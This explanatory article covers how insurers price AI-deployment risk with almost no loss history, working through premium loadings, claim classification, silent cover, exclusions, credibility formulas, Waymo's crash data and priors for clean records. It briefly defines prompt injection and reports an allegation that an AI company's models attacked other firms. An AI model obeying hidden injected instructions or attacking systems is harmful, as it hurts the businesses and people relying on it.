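# Pricing the risk of advanced AI deployments when there is almost no loss history

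## What an insurance price contains, and what AI's loss record holds

In an insurance contract, the insurer takes a fixed payment, called a premium, and promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. The insurer has to set the premium before it knows what those losses will cost. For most risks, it can base the price on past losses. Car insurers have decades of records on millions of drivers, so an actuary, the specialist who works out insurance prices, can estimate next year's cost from past claims with modest corrections.

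AI has very little loss history. Businesses have only recently begun to give real work to AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records instead of only producing text. Few of the resulting losses have reached insurers labeled as AI losses. Insurers had the same problem with nuclear reactors, terrorism and computer crime, and sold policies anyway. How they price such risks is easier to understand after seeing what goes into a price when the data are good.

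### The parts of a premium

An actuary starts with exposure, the amount of activity insured. A convenient unit for AI is the deployment-year, which is one AI deployment insured for one year. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the size of a loss. Frequency times average severity gives the expected loss, the part of the premium meant to pay claims.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent answers customers and issues refunds (all the numbers here are invented). Agents of this kind cause one loss in every 40 deployment-years, a frequency of 0.025 a year. Four in five losses are batches of wrong refunds that cost $50,000, and one in five is a leak of customer records that costs $3 million. Average severity is then 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $3 million = $640,000, and the expected loss is 0.025 × $640,000 = $16,000 a year.

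No insurer would promise to pay all of that. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays. With a limit of $1 million, the average payment falls to 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $1 million = $240,000, and the insurer's expected loss falls to $6,000 a year. The retailer still bears the other $10,000 a year in expected losses, because it pays $2 million of every large leak itself.

On top of the expected loss come the loadings, which are everything else in the premium:

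| Part of the premium | Amount per deployment-year |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, after the policy limit | $6,000 |
| Expenses: commission, underwriting, claims handling | $3,000 |
| Profit and the cost of capital | $1,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $2,000 |
| **Premium** | **$12,000** |

The cost of capital is the return that investors want for supplying the money an insurer must keep ready for a bad year. The charge for uncertainty covers the chance that the actuary has misjudged the frequency or severity of losses. This charge is small for car insurance but can be very large for a risk that nobody has measured.

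Insurers judge the result afterwards by the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. If this insurer covers 1,000 such deployments for a year, it earns $12 million in premiums and expects 25 losses totaling $6 million in claims, for a loss ratio of 50%. If the true frequency is instead one loss in 20 deployment-years, expected claims double to $12 million and the expected loss ratio rises to 100%, leaving nothing for expenses or profit. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would be a good one in AI insurance, although it is a bad mistake in car insurance.

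Half of the $12,000 is also unrelated to expected claims, which matters to anyone trying to estimate the danger of AI from the price of insuring it.

### Who buys the cover

The retailer is a deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own operations. Deployers mostly suffer familiar losses, common enough that some have already appeared in long-standing types of insurance. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reported that underwriters of lawyers' errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes, see losses rising as lawyers adopt AI.

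The vendor of an AI product may be liable for harm the product does to customers or strangers. Such losses are rarer and larger. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives an example from the insurer Allianz Commercial, in which the victim of a truck crash claimed that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot. Allianz thinks a case like that could cost the insurance industry about $100 million.

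Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have so far mainly faced lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over attacks by its models on the AI company Hugging Face and others (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). A month earlier, eight states sued OpenAI over harm that they say its chatbot did to children (Novak Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). Both suits are only allegations at this stage, and the litigation could take years. Other possible losses have no precedent. Anthropic, another frontier developer, tells prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

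These buyers pose different problems for an actuary. A thousand deployers with similar agents produce 1,000 deployment-years every year, so we will know fairly soon how often they have losses if somebody counts them. If there are ten frontier developers, they produce only 100 company-years in a decade, and with luck that record will never include the loss that matters most.

### What the record holds in late 2026

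Businesses place AI second in Allianz's annual ranking of their risks, but it does not make the top 20 in insurance claims data. According to Hinton, Allianz attributes the gap mostly to how claims are labelled. Insurers book AI losses as cyber claims, as product liability, or under directors' and officers' cover (D&O, which pays when investors or others sue a company's leadership), and most insurers cannot yet track what AI contributed. The insured business often does not know either, because employees use public AI tools without telling anyone. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's new centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but nobody can check how large the total is until insurers go back and relabel their claims.

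Public counts of AI incidents and lawsuits are rising. Allianz cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tally of 179 reported AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Investors brought seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, many of them over "AI washing", or overstating what a company's AI can do. According to the FBI, AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025.

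Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research institute, examined the kinds of harm behind such counts in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026. Hinton (2026) describes their method in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. They read the policy documents that insurers file with US state regulators, databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and enacted state laws. They took 713 public incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) from the AI Incident Database, and 249 lawsuits over the same technology from the Database of AI Litigation. From these they identified six root causes: model error, security weaknesses, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud by malicious users, and misconduct by management.

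The two sets of records are very different. Of the 713 incidents, 599 (84%) concern misinformation and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) told insurance brokers on 1 October that clients who deploy AI barely appear in the data. An actuary pricing the retailer's refund agent can therefore learn little from most of these records about how often the agent will go wrong.

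### Why an incident is not a claim

A paid claim means that someone held a policy and that an insurer investigated the loss, agreed that the policy applied, and recorded the payment. An incident is only a report that something happened. A deepfake of a politician may harm the public without costing any insured business money, and Romanosky and Robinson caution that confirmation of the incidents in these databases remains incomplete. A lawsuit is closer to a claim because it names a defendant and a grievance, but it may fail, settle years later for an undisclosed sum, or concern conduct that the defendant's policy excludes.

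Public databases also depend on what people choose to report. A deepfake of a celebrity gets into the news, but an AI purchasing agent's order for the wrong parts probably doesn't, even though that mistake is much closer to what a deployer wants to insure.

The lack of exposure data is a worse problem, because without it an actuary cannot even tell from incident counts whether AI use is becoming more or less dangerous. Incidents in the MIT tally rose about two and a half times between 2023 and 2025. If the number of AI deployments grew fivefold over those years, incidents per deployment fell by half, but if it grew by only 50%, they rose by about 70%.

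Insurers that already sell cyber cover have claims data with known exposure. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to examine how AI is changing cyber risk. Because the number of policyholders is known, an actuary can calculate how often claims occur. But that frequency describes cyber claims among firms that bought cyber policies, and those firms did not buy them to cover mistakes by their own AI agents. Insurers can fill some of the gap with technical tests of the AI systems, but test results are not records of paid claims.

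### An AI loss or a cyber loss?

Even a large and thoroughly investigated loss may be hard to classify as an AI loss. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

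Allianz sorts AI losses into four categories, and the theft doesn't fit neatly into any of them. A "direct" AI loss comes from an AI system's own mistake, decision or output, but this tool did harm only because criminals had taken it over. An "AI-accelerated" loss is one where AI increases the scale of fraud or attack, but Allianz's examples involve attackers using AI, whereas this tool belonged to the victim. "AI-related" losses involve governance, legal or third-party problems in which AI is a major factor, which might fit if Binance had guarded the tool badly. "AI-dependency" losses happen when heavy reliance on AI makes some other failure worse, which seems the worst fit.

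The choice of category matters because the amount stolen is about seven times the FBI's whole figure for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025. If an analyst counts the theft as an AI loss, it dominates a record of otherwise modest losses. For pricing, it is more useful to ask how much less likely or less costly the theft would have been if Binance had never deployed the tool. If the thieves could not have succeeded without it, the loss belongs in the price of deploying such tools. If they could have got in another way, most of the loss belongs in the price of insuring a cryptocurrency exchange. Segal's argument that the tool was the only new element does not settle this, because the tool could have been new without being essential. The $6.3 billion figure is the amount stolen, not what insurers may end up paying.

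Policy wording raises the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Existing wording leaves room to argue about whether this counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", the event that a cyber policy covers. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI scenarios: a payment fraud that uses a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. They wrote that each involves different policies but, as *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out, did not specify which.

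Insurers classify some risks by habit. Researchers searched 76 filings from 49 insurers and reinsurers and found that six companies mentioned deepfakes, all under cybersecurity, according to Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims File*.

### Silence, exclusions and a few dedicated policies

Most AI cover today exists because insurers have not excluded AI from their policies. Leung and colleagues use the term "silent-AI exposure" for a loss that involves AI and falls under a policy not clearly written with AI in mind. For example, a law firm's errors and omissions (E&O) policy covers negligent work, so it may well pay for a loss caused by a citation that an AI model invented, even though the insurer never charged for that possibility.

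The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover of this kind, PYMNTS reports in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells the alternative, so it has an interest in the finding. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and people from insurers, brokers and universities, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. They found that the exposure is concentrated in cyber, D&O, general liability and technology E&O policies.

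Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry about silent cover is exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent policies already cover AI liability, and that express AI cover will grow from small beginnings as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right that claimants will get paid, but Romanosky and Robinson are less comfortable, since silence keeps cover possible while making a dispute more likely. For the actuary, silence is harmful even if every claim is paid promptly. The premium has no AI component, the claim isn't labelled as AI-related, and the loss is counted in the loss ratio of lawyers' E&O, so an insurer could pay AI claims for years without building an AI loss history.

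Insurers are also excluding AI from their policies. Verisk's ISO unit, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Hinton notes that ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions, so the 80% is only an upper bound on their use. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for its specialty lines, which applies to almost any use of AI, including a company's public statements about it. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions (E&O) policies.

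One defence of the exclusions is that AI fails the usual tests of an insurable risk. Insurers apply the Berliner criteria, which include that losses be random and assessable and that the largest possible loss be bounded. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI fails three of the criteria and strains five more. The association stresses the size of the maximum and average losses, and how much less the insurer knows than the buyer.

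That verdict seems too sweeping to apply to all AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual decay of a model's accuracy as the world diverges from its training data, since 2018. A buyer and an insurer can measure drift together. Armilla began selling AI liability cover with Lloyd's backing in 2025, AIUC emerged the same year, and Coalition covers certain deepfake frauds. Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that insurers are deciding how to handle AI risk one peril at a time. The only problem they regard as new is accumulation, in which a fault in a widely shared model causes losses on many policies at once. Their evidence is largely what insurers advertise, and they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

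Outsiders cannot yet study the prices of these dedicated policies. When Romanosky and Robinson looked, no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, the part of US insurance where companies file their policies with state regulators.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, a large buyer of insurance, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the US public. In it, Anthropic warns that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic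 AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later shareholder suits, so they list nearly everything that might go wrong, and the warning is not an estimate of probability. But it is consistent with what people trying to build the market believe. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers could be selling express AI policies with multibillion-dollar limits by 2030, but not without coordination across the industry.

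*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports two other, more concrete disclosures. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement over the use of pirated books in training, even though the loss was of a familiar legal type and a known size. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses with no ceiling on the amount, whereas insurance policies have limits. A developer with $100 million of cover that owed $400 million under such indemnities would have to find $300 million itself. Indemnities also combine many customers' small exposures into one large exposure for a single company.

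Anthropic could pay for much of this itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough for 87 settlements of that size. Anthropic can therefore go without insurance for losses on that scale, and may do so if it finds insurers' prices too high. A catastrophe like those it describes to investors could exhaust both the insurance and the $131 billion, leaving the people harmed to bear the remaining losses.

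## How much weight a short record deserves

An insurer that starts selling AI cover soon has a loss record of its own, but a short one. Say it has insured ten refund agents for a year and paid no claims. Taken alone, that record puts the loss rate at zero, and an insurer that priced on it would collect nothing toward future claims. Ignoring the record would be wasteful too, because ten claim-free deployment-years are some evidence that the agents are safe. Actuaries compromise with a weighted average:

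estimated loss rate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × outside estimate

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. The outside estimate is what the insurer would have used with no record, such as an average for similar risks or an expert's judgement. The insurer then multiplies the loss rate by average severity and adds the loadings.

American actuaries used such averages for decades before anyone could properly justify them. Whitney published the first comprehensive account in 1918. In *Credibility Procedures* (1950), Arthur Bailey complained that Whitney first assumed some loss rates were more common than others, then treated them all as equally likely midway through the mathematics. Bailey derived Z from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence. Most statisticians of the time kept prior knowledge out of their estimates. Bailey thought one of their standard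 methods, which picks the loss rate that best fits the data, "would be suicidal" for an insurer, because for many risks the most likely record is no losses. In 1967 Hans Bühlmann derived a weight of the same form without assuming any particular distribution of loss rates.

### The 1,082-claim standard

The older way to choose Z starts from the number of claims a record needs before it can stand alone. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A count that should be 100 typically misses by about 10, or 10%, and a count that should be 10,000 misses by about 100, or 1%. When the expected number is m, there is a 90% chance that the actual number falls within 1.645 × √m of it. To keep that margin to 5% of m, the actuary solves

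1.645 × √m = 0.05 × m

and gets m = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

Longley-Cook noted in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* that actuaries often used the number of claims that gives a 90% chance of being within 5%, but conceded that both percentages are arbitrary. An actuary who wants a 99% chance of being within 2.5% needs 10,623 claims, while one who accepts a 90% chance of being within 10% needs only 271.

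A smaller record gets partial weight. In the weighted average, Z shrinks the random error of the insurer's own record, so a record of n claims contributes a margin of Z × 1.645 ÷ √n. Holding that margin at 5% gives

Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)

A hundred claims therefore earn a weight of 0.30, and ten claims earn 0.10.

The refund agents in the earlier example had one loss in every 40 deployment-years. At that rate, 1,082 claims take about 43,000 deployment-years, so an insurer covering 1,000 such agents would wait 43 years for full credibility.

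A worse defect for anyone pricing AI is that, when n is the number of claims that occurred, the rule gives no weight to a record with no claims, whether it covers ten deployment-years or ten million. JuliaActuary's *Bayesian vs Limited Fluctuation Experience Analysis* makes the same objection, that Z ignores exposure, and tests the rule on car claims from the insurer Allstate. In predicting 2007 claims for each make and model from 2005 and 2006 claims, a Bayesian method had about 16% less total error than the square-root rule. One version of the square-root rule came closer on the grand total, but only because its errors happened to cancel out.

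### Bühlmann's weight

Bühlmann's approach picks the Z that makes the estimate as accurate as possible on average. Suppose that deployments which look alike have different true loss rates, with mean m and variance τ². Each deployment's losses also vary by chance from year to year, with variance s², so an average over n years has variance s²/n. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then

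Z² × s²/n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

The left-hand term is the cost of trusting a noisy record. The right-hand term is the cost of treating this deployment as if it were average. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²/n) = n ÷ (n + k), where k = s²/τ²

So k measures how large luck is relative to real differences between agents. If all refund agents are about equally safe, τ² is small and k is large, because a good year for one agent is mostly luck. If some agents are far more dangerous than others, k is small and a few years of experience are informative. *About the Justification of Experience Rating* (2010) explains that k is also the amount of exposure at which the record and the outside estimate get equal weight.

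An established insurer can estimate τ² by comparing its many policyholders. An insurer new to AI has few to compare, so τ² has to represent the insurer's own doubt about the outside estimate. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, complained that actuaries had never faced the question "How much confidence do I have in the current rate?" In his example, an actuary believes that an accident rate is 10%. If the standard deviation is half a percentage point, that belief carries as much weight as 3,597 observations. If it is two points, the belief carries as much weight as 222.

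Insurers may struggle to estimate k, which determines how much weight an account's own record gets, even with good data. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) fitted k to ten years of results from 96 US commercial car insurers, treating each insurer as one account and measuring exposure by premium. A single k for all of them came to 17,547, but fitting the smallest third separately gave 577 and the largest third 51,360. A typical small account gets a weight of 0.16 from the shared k and 0.85 from its own group's k. Morris's preferred model, which estimates everything together, gives about 0.62. No comparable data exist for AI insurers, so for now k for an AI agent is a guess, and the insurer should check how much the price changes under different guesses.

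### Ten deployment-years without a claim

Bayes' theorem gives Bühlmann's formula exactly if claims are Poisson and the prior is a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. A gamma prior has two parameters, a and b, with mean a/b and variance a/b². It works like an imaginary earlier record of a claims in b deployment-years. If the real record then adds c claims in n deployment-years, the revised distribution is another gamma, with parameters a + c and b + n. Its mean is

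(a + c) ÷ (b + n) = [n ÷ (n + b)] × (c/n) + [b ÷ (n + b)] × (a/b)

On the right, c/n is the insurer's own experience and a/b is the outside estimate, so this is the credibility formula with k = b. Bailey found the result in 1950, and textbooks such as *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) still teach it.

In an example with invented numbers, two AI agents have each run for ten deployment-years. One issues refunds and has an outside estimate of a 2% chance of a loss each year, with k = 25. The other controls equipment in a chemical plant and has an outside estimate of 0.1%, with k = 500.

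| | Refund agent | Plant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate | 2% | 0.1% |
| k, in deployment-years | 25 | 500 |
| Z after 10 deployment-years | 10 ÷ 35 = 0.29 | 10 ÷ 510 = 0.02 |
| Estimate after no claims | 1.43% | 0.098% |
| Estimate after one claim | 4.29% | 0.29% |

If the average payment is $240,000 for both agents, the clean record cuts the refund agent's expected loss from $4,800 a year to about $3,430. The same record cuts the plant agent's expected loss from $240 a year to $235.

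Relative to the estimated loss rate, the actuary is equally uncertain about both agents, because each prior amounts to half a claim, spread over 500 deployment-years for the plant agent and 25 for the other. But everyone expected the chemical plant to go ten years without a loss. Even if the true rate were five times the estimate, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no loss in that time.

One claim changes both estimates a great deal. It nearly triples the plant agent's rate even though Z is only 0.02, because one loss in ten years is an observed rate of 10%, a hundred times the outside estimate. When Z is low, the price therefore falls slowly over claim-free years but can rise sharply after a single claim.

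The insurer needs 500 claim-free deployment-years to halve its estimate for the plant agent. A thousand similar plants would supply them in six months. If the insurer used the same prior for a catastrophe at a frontier developer, ten developers would need to operate for 50 years without one to halve that estimate.

### What Waymo's miles can and cannot settle

Driverless cars have a far more extensive record than other AI systems. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, Waymo's rate amounts to about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15% either way.

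Waymo has an interest in the result, but an outside study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage.

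There is less evidence about more serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. That is enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, but it is a poor basis for a price, because the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles (a round number for illustration), an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a one in 15 chance of driving 271 million miles without a fatal crash.

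Crash counts also differ from insurance claim counts. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims as a proxy for collisions that were the car's fault. According to Waymo (2024), the study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and drew its human baseline from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, which were 88% and 92% fewer than the baseline. Compared with recent car models with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

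Insurers lack this kind of evidence for refund agents: real claims, known exposure and a matched comparison. It is also a good test of the two credibility formulas. Waymo's two claims were 92% fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 25 human claims, or roughly one per million miles. If an insurer uses that human rate as its outside estimate, the square-root rule gives Waymo's two claims a weight of 0.04, and the insurer would charge Waymo for 0.96 claims per million miles, almost the human rate. That can't be right, because about 23 of the 25 expected claims didn't happen.

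Bühlmann's formula does much better if the insurer started out uncertain. With a prior standard deviation as large as the prior estimate, k is one million miles, Z is 0.96 and the new estimate is 0.11 claims per million miles. An insurer that was nearly sure that driverless cars crash as often as people do, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, would have a k of 25 million miles and would still charge for 0.54 claims per million miles. Its greater prior confidence alone would make it charge nearly five times as much on the same evidence.

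More data doesn't always bring more weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied Bühlmann's method to 648 reported Waymo crashes in the same four cities, over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles against 5.59 overall, but its own record got a weight of only 0.46, which gave an estimate of 4.37. Austin's record got 0.12. If the counts had varied only by Poisson chance, every city's weight would have been about 0.9 or more. The weights were lower because Jang measured the noise from how each city's crash rate varied between quarters and software versions, and evidently it varied a lot. Some of that variation may be real, and some may be error in the mileage, which Jang had to estimate from Waymo's published totals.

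### When the insured model changes

Both formulas assume that the loss rate stays the same while the record builds up. That is roughly true for human drivers, but Jang points out that every Waymo software release suddenly changes the insured risk. General AI models are also replaced quickly, and a refund agent can keep its name and insurance policy while its underlying model changes within months. Even if the model stays the same, its environment can change, for example when attackers learn a new way to trick it.

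*A Claim Score for Dynamic Claim Counts Modeling* (2018) notes that the simple versions of credibility count a ten-year-old claim as heavily as last year's. Andrew Harvey and Cristiano Fernandes published a remedy for count data in 1989, which actuaries have since adapted. Before adding each new year, the actuary multiplies the old claims and the old exposure by the same factor, between 0 and 1. The average rate in the old record stays the same, but the record counts for less. The original version also reduces the weight of the prior, but an insurer that still trusts its outside estimate can keep k fixed and discount only its own experience.

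Take an insurer that covers ten refund agents every year for ten years and never pays a claim, with the same 2% outside estimate and k = 25:

| Weight that old experience keeps each year | Effective deployment-years | Z | Estimated loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.40% |
| 80% | 45 | 0.64 | 0.72% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.44 | 1.11% |
| 25% | 13 | 0.35 | 1.30% |

The bottom row would fit an agent that changes models twice a year, if each change halves the relevance of the earlier record. After ten perfect years, the insurer has barely more evidence than after one. Waiting longer won't help, because at that discount ten agents can never supply more than about 13 effective deployment-years. For the plant agent, with k = 500, Z would never reach 0.03.

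Another method treats the old and new models as related but different risks. Suppose that the loss rates of an agent's successive releases vary around that agent's own long-run average with variance w, and that these averages vary from agent to agent with variance τ². The old record is then an imperfect guide for two reasons, chance and the change of model, and the weight becomes

Z = τ² ÷ (τ² + w + s²/n)

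More exposure reduces the sampling variance, s²/n, but not w, the variance between releases of the same agent. If an agent's releases vary around its own average as much as different agents' averages vary around the overall mean, w equals τ², and even an unlimited record under the old model gets a weight of at most one half. Jang's model includes an effect for each software version, so the data help determine how much experience carries over from one version to the next.

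The discount is hard to choose. Morris estimated it from the car insurers' results, and it varied widely with account size. For the largest accounts, each year got only 13% of the weight of the year after it, compared with 60% for small accounts. Combined with better choices of k and of the outside estimate, discounting cut prediction error by about a quarter. But when Morris simply added the discount to an otherwise improved Bühlmann formula, the error for small accounts rose by 34%. Discarding old years works for a large account because its latest year is already informative, but it leaves a small account with mostly noise.

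Like small accounts, AI insurers have little data, and their risk may change faster than any car fleet's. They also can't yet use their own results to estimate how much to discount older years, since Morris recommends at least five years of history for that. Growth helps, because it makes more of the record recent. In the four cities where Waymo has driven longest, 35% of its driverless miles up to June 2026 came in the last six months of that period, so discounting the early years loses relatively little data. Similarly, if an insurer's AI business triples every year, about two-thirds of its record comes from the latest year, even before older years are discounted.

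## Choosing a prior when no loss has occurred

In 1954, the chief executive of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, how likely it was that two passenger planes would collide in midair. Longley-Cook, who also wrote the introduction to credibility theory mentioned earlier, knew of no such collision, and nobody had an outside estimate, so the credibility formula could not help him.

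According to Goldman in *Bayes' Gift*, Longley-Cook found some general data on airline accidents and replied on 6 January 1955. He wrote that, other conditions being equal, the company should expect "anything from 0 to 4" collisions over the next ten years. He thought a collision was too likely to ignore in pricing and that reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for themselves) was essential.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. In December 1960 two more collided over New York, killing 134. Two collisions fell in the middle of Longley-Cook's range, but a range that wide was likely to contain the outcome. His advice was more useful than his forecast, because an insurer that followed it had charged something for the risk and passed part of it on.

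A first loss can change the risk itself as well as the estimate. The Grand Canyon crash was a major reason the Federal Aviation Agency was created in 1958 and air traffic control changed so much, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. The New York collision happened while those changes were under way (the FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*).

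Even the count of zero depended on defining the event as a midair collision between two passenger planes. In 1942 an army bomber had hit an airliner and killed 12 people, after the two pilots arranged at a party to meet in the air, as the Evening Post's *Fatal Air Rendezvous* (1942) reported.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an insurer has covered AI agents for 200 deployment-years without a loss. If losses arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n deployment-years is e^(−λn). At a true rate of 0.5% a year, or one loss per 200 deployment-years, that chance is 37%. At 0.1%, it is 82%. A clean record is therefore quite compatible with either of these nonzero rates.

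High rates are less compatible with it. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, the actuary solves

e^(−λn) = 0.05

and gets λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 deployment-years it gives 1.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such records would be clean.

RAND used the same calculation to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses this figure as its point of comparison.

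### Three priors that claim to assume nothing

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the claim rate, but calculating an expected loss requires an average over possible rates, which requires a prior. With the gamma prior described earlier, an actuary with no outside information sets b, the number of imaginary deployment-years, to zero. After n real deployment-years without a claim, the estimated rate is a/n, so the actuary's choice of a, the number of imaginary claims, determines the price.

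A uniform prior treats every rate as equally likely. After a clean record, the probability of each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λn). This distribution has a mean of 1/n, so a is one. The prior isn't neutral. It makes a rate between 1% and 10% a hundred times as likely as one between 0.01% and 0.1%, because the first range is a hundred times as wide. It also isn't uniform in the average time between losses, although that is another way of stating the rate.

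Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives consistent answers whichever of those scales the actuary uses. For a Poisson rate λ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√λ, so a = 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5/n.

An actuary who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the rate might prefer a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate, with equal weight on each factor of ten. This prior gives no usable answer for AI catastrophes, although it seems the most honest description of ignorance about them. It is proportional to 1/λ, so a is zero and the estimate after a clean record is zero. There is also no proper distribution to average, because after n clean deployment-years the curve is e^(−λn)/λ, and the area under it between a tiny rate ε and any fixed rate grows without limit, like ln(1/ε), as ε shrinks. The probability therefore concentrates near a rate of zero.

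When no loss has occurred, a log-uniform prior gives a usable estimate only if the actuary sets a lowest possible loss rate, and the price then depends heavily on that floor. After 200 deployment-years without a loss, the estimated annual loss rate is 0.15% with a floor of one in 10,000, 0.06% with a floor of one in a million, and 0.03% with a floor of one in a billion, and nobody has evidence for choosing between those floors.

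To calculate a price from the 200 deployment-years, we can assume that the policy limit is $100 million, every loss reaches that limit, and expenses, profit and capital make up 40% of the premium (all invented numbers).

| Basis for the loss rate | Rate per deployment-year | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, 0.5/n | 0.25% | $250,000 | $417,000 |
| Uniform prior, 1/n | 0.5% | $500,000 | $833,000 |
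| Rule of three, 3/n | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

The bottom row is based on the upper limit, so it isn't an expected loss. An insurer that accepts the uniform prior but bases its premium on the upper limit has added $1 million for uncertainty without labeling it as a loading. It would do better to show the expected loss and the loading separately, since otherwise readers will mistake the insurer's caution for a higher expected loss.

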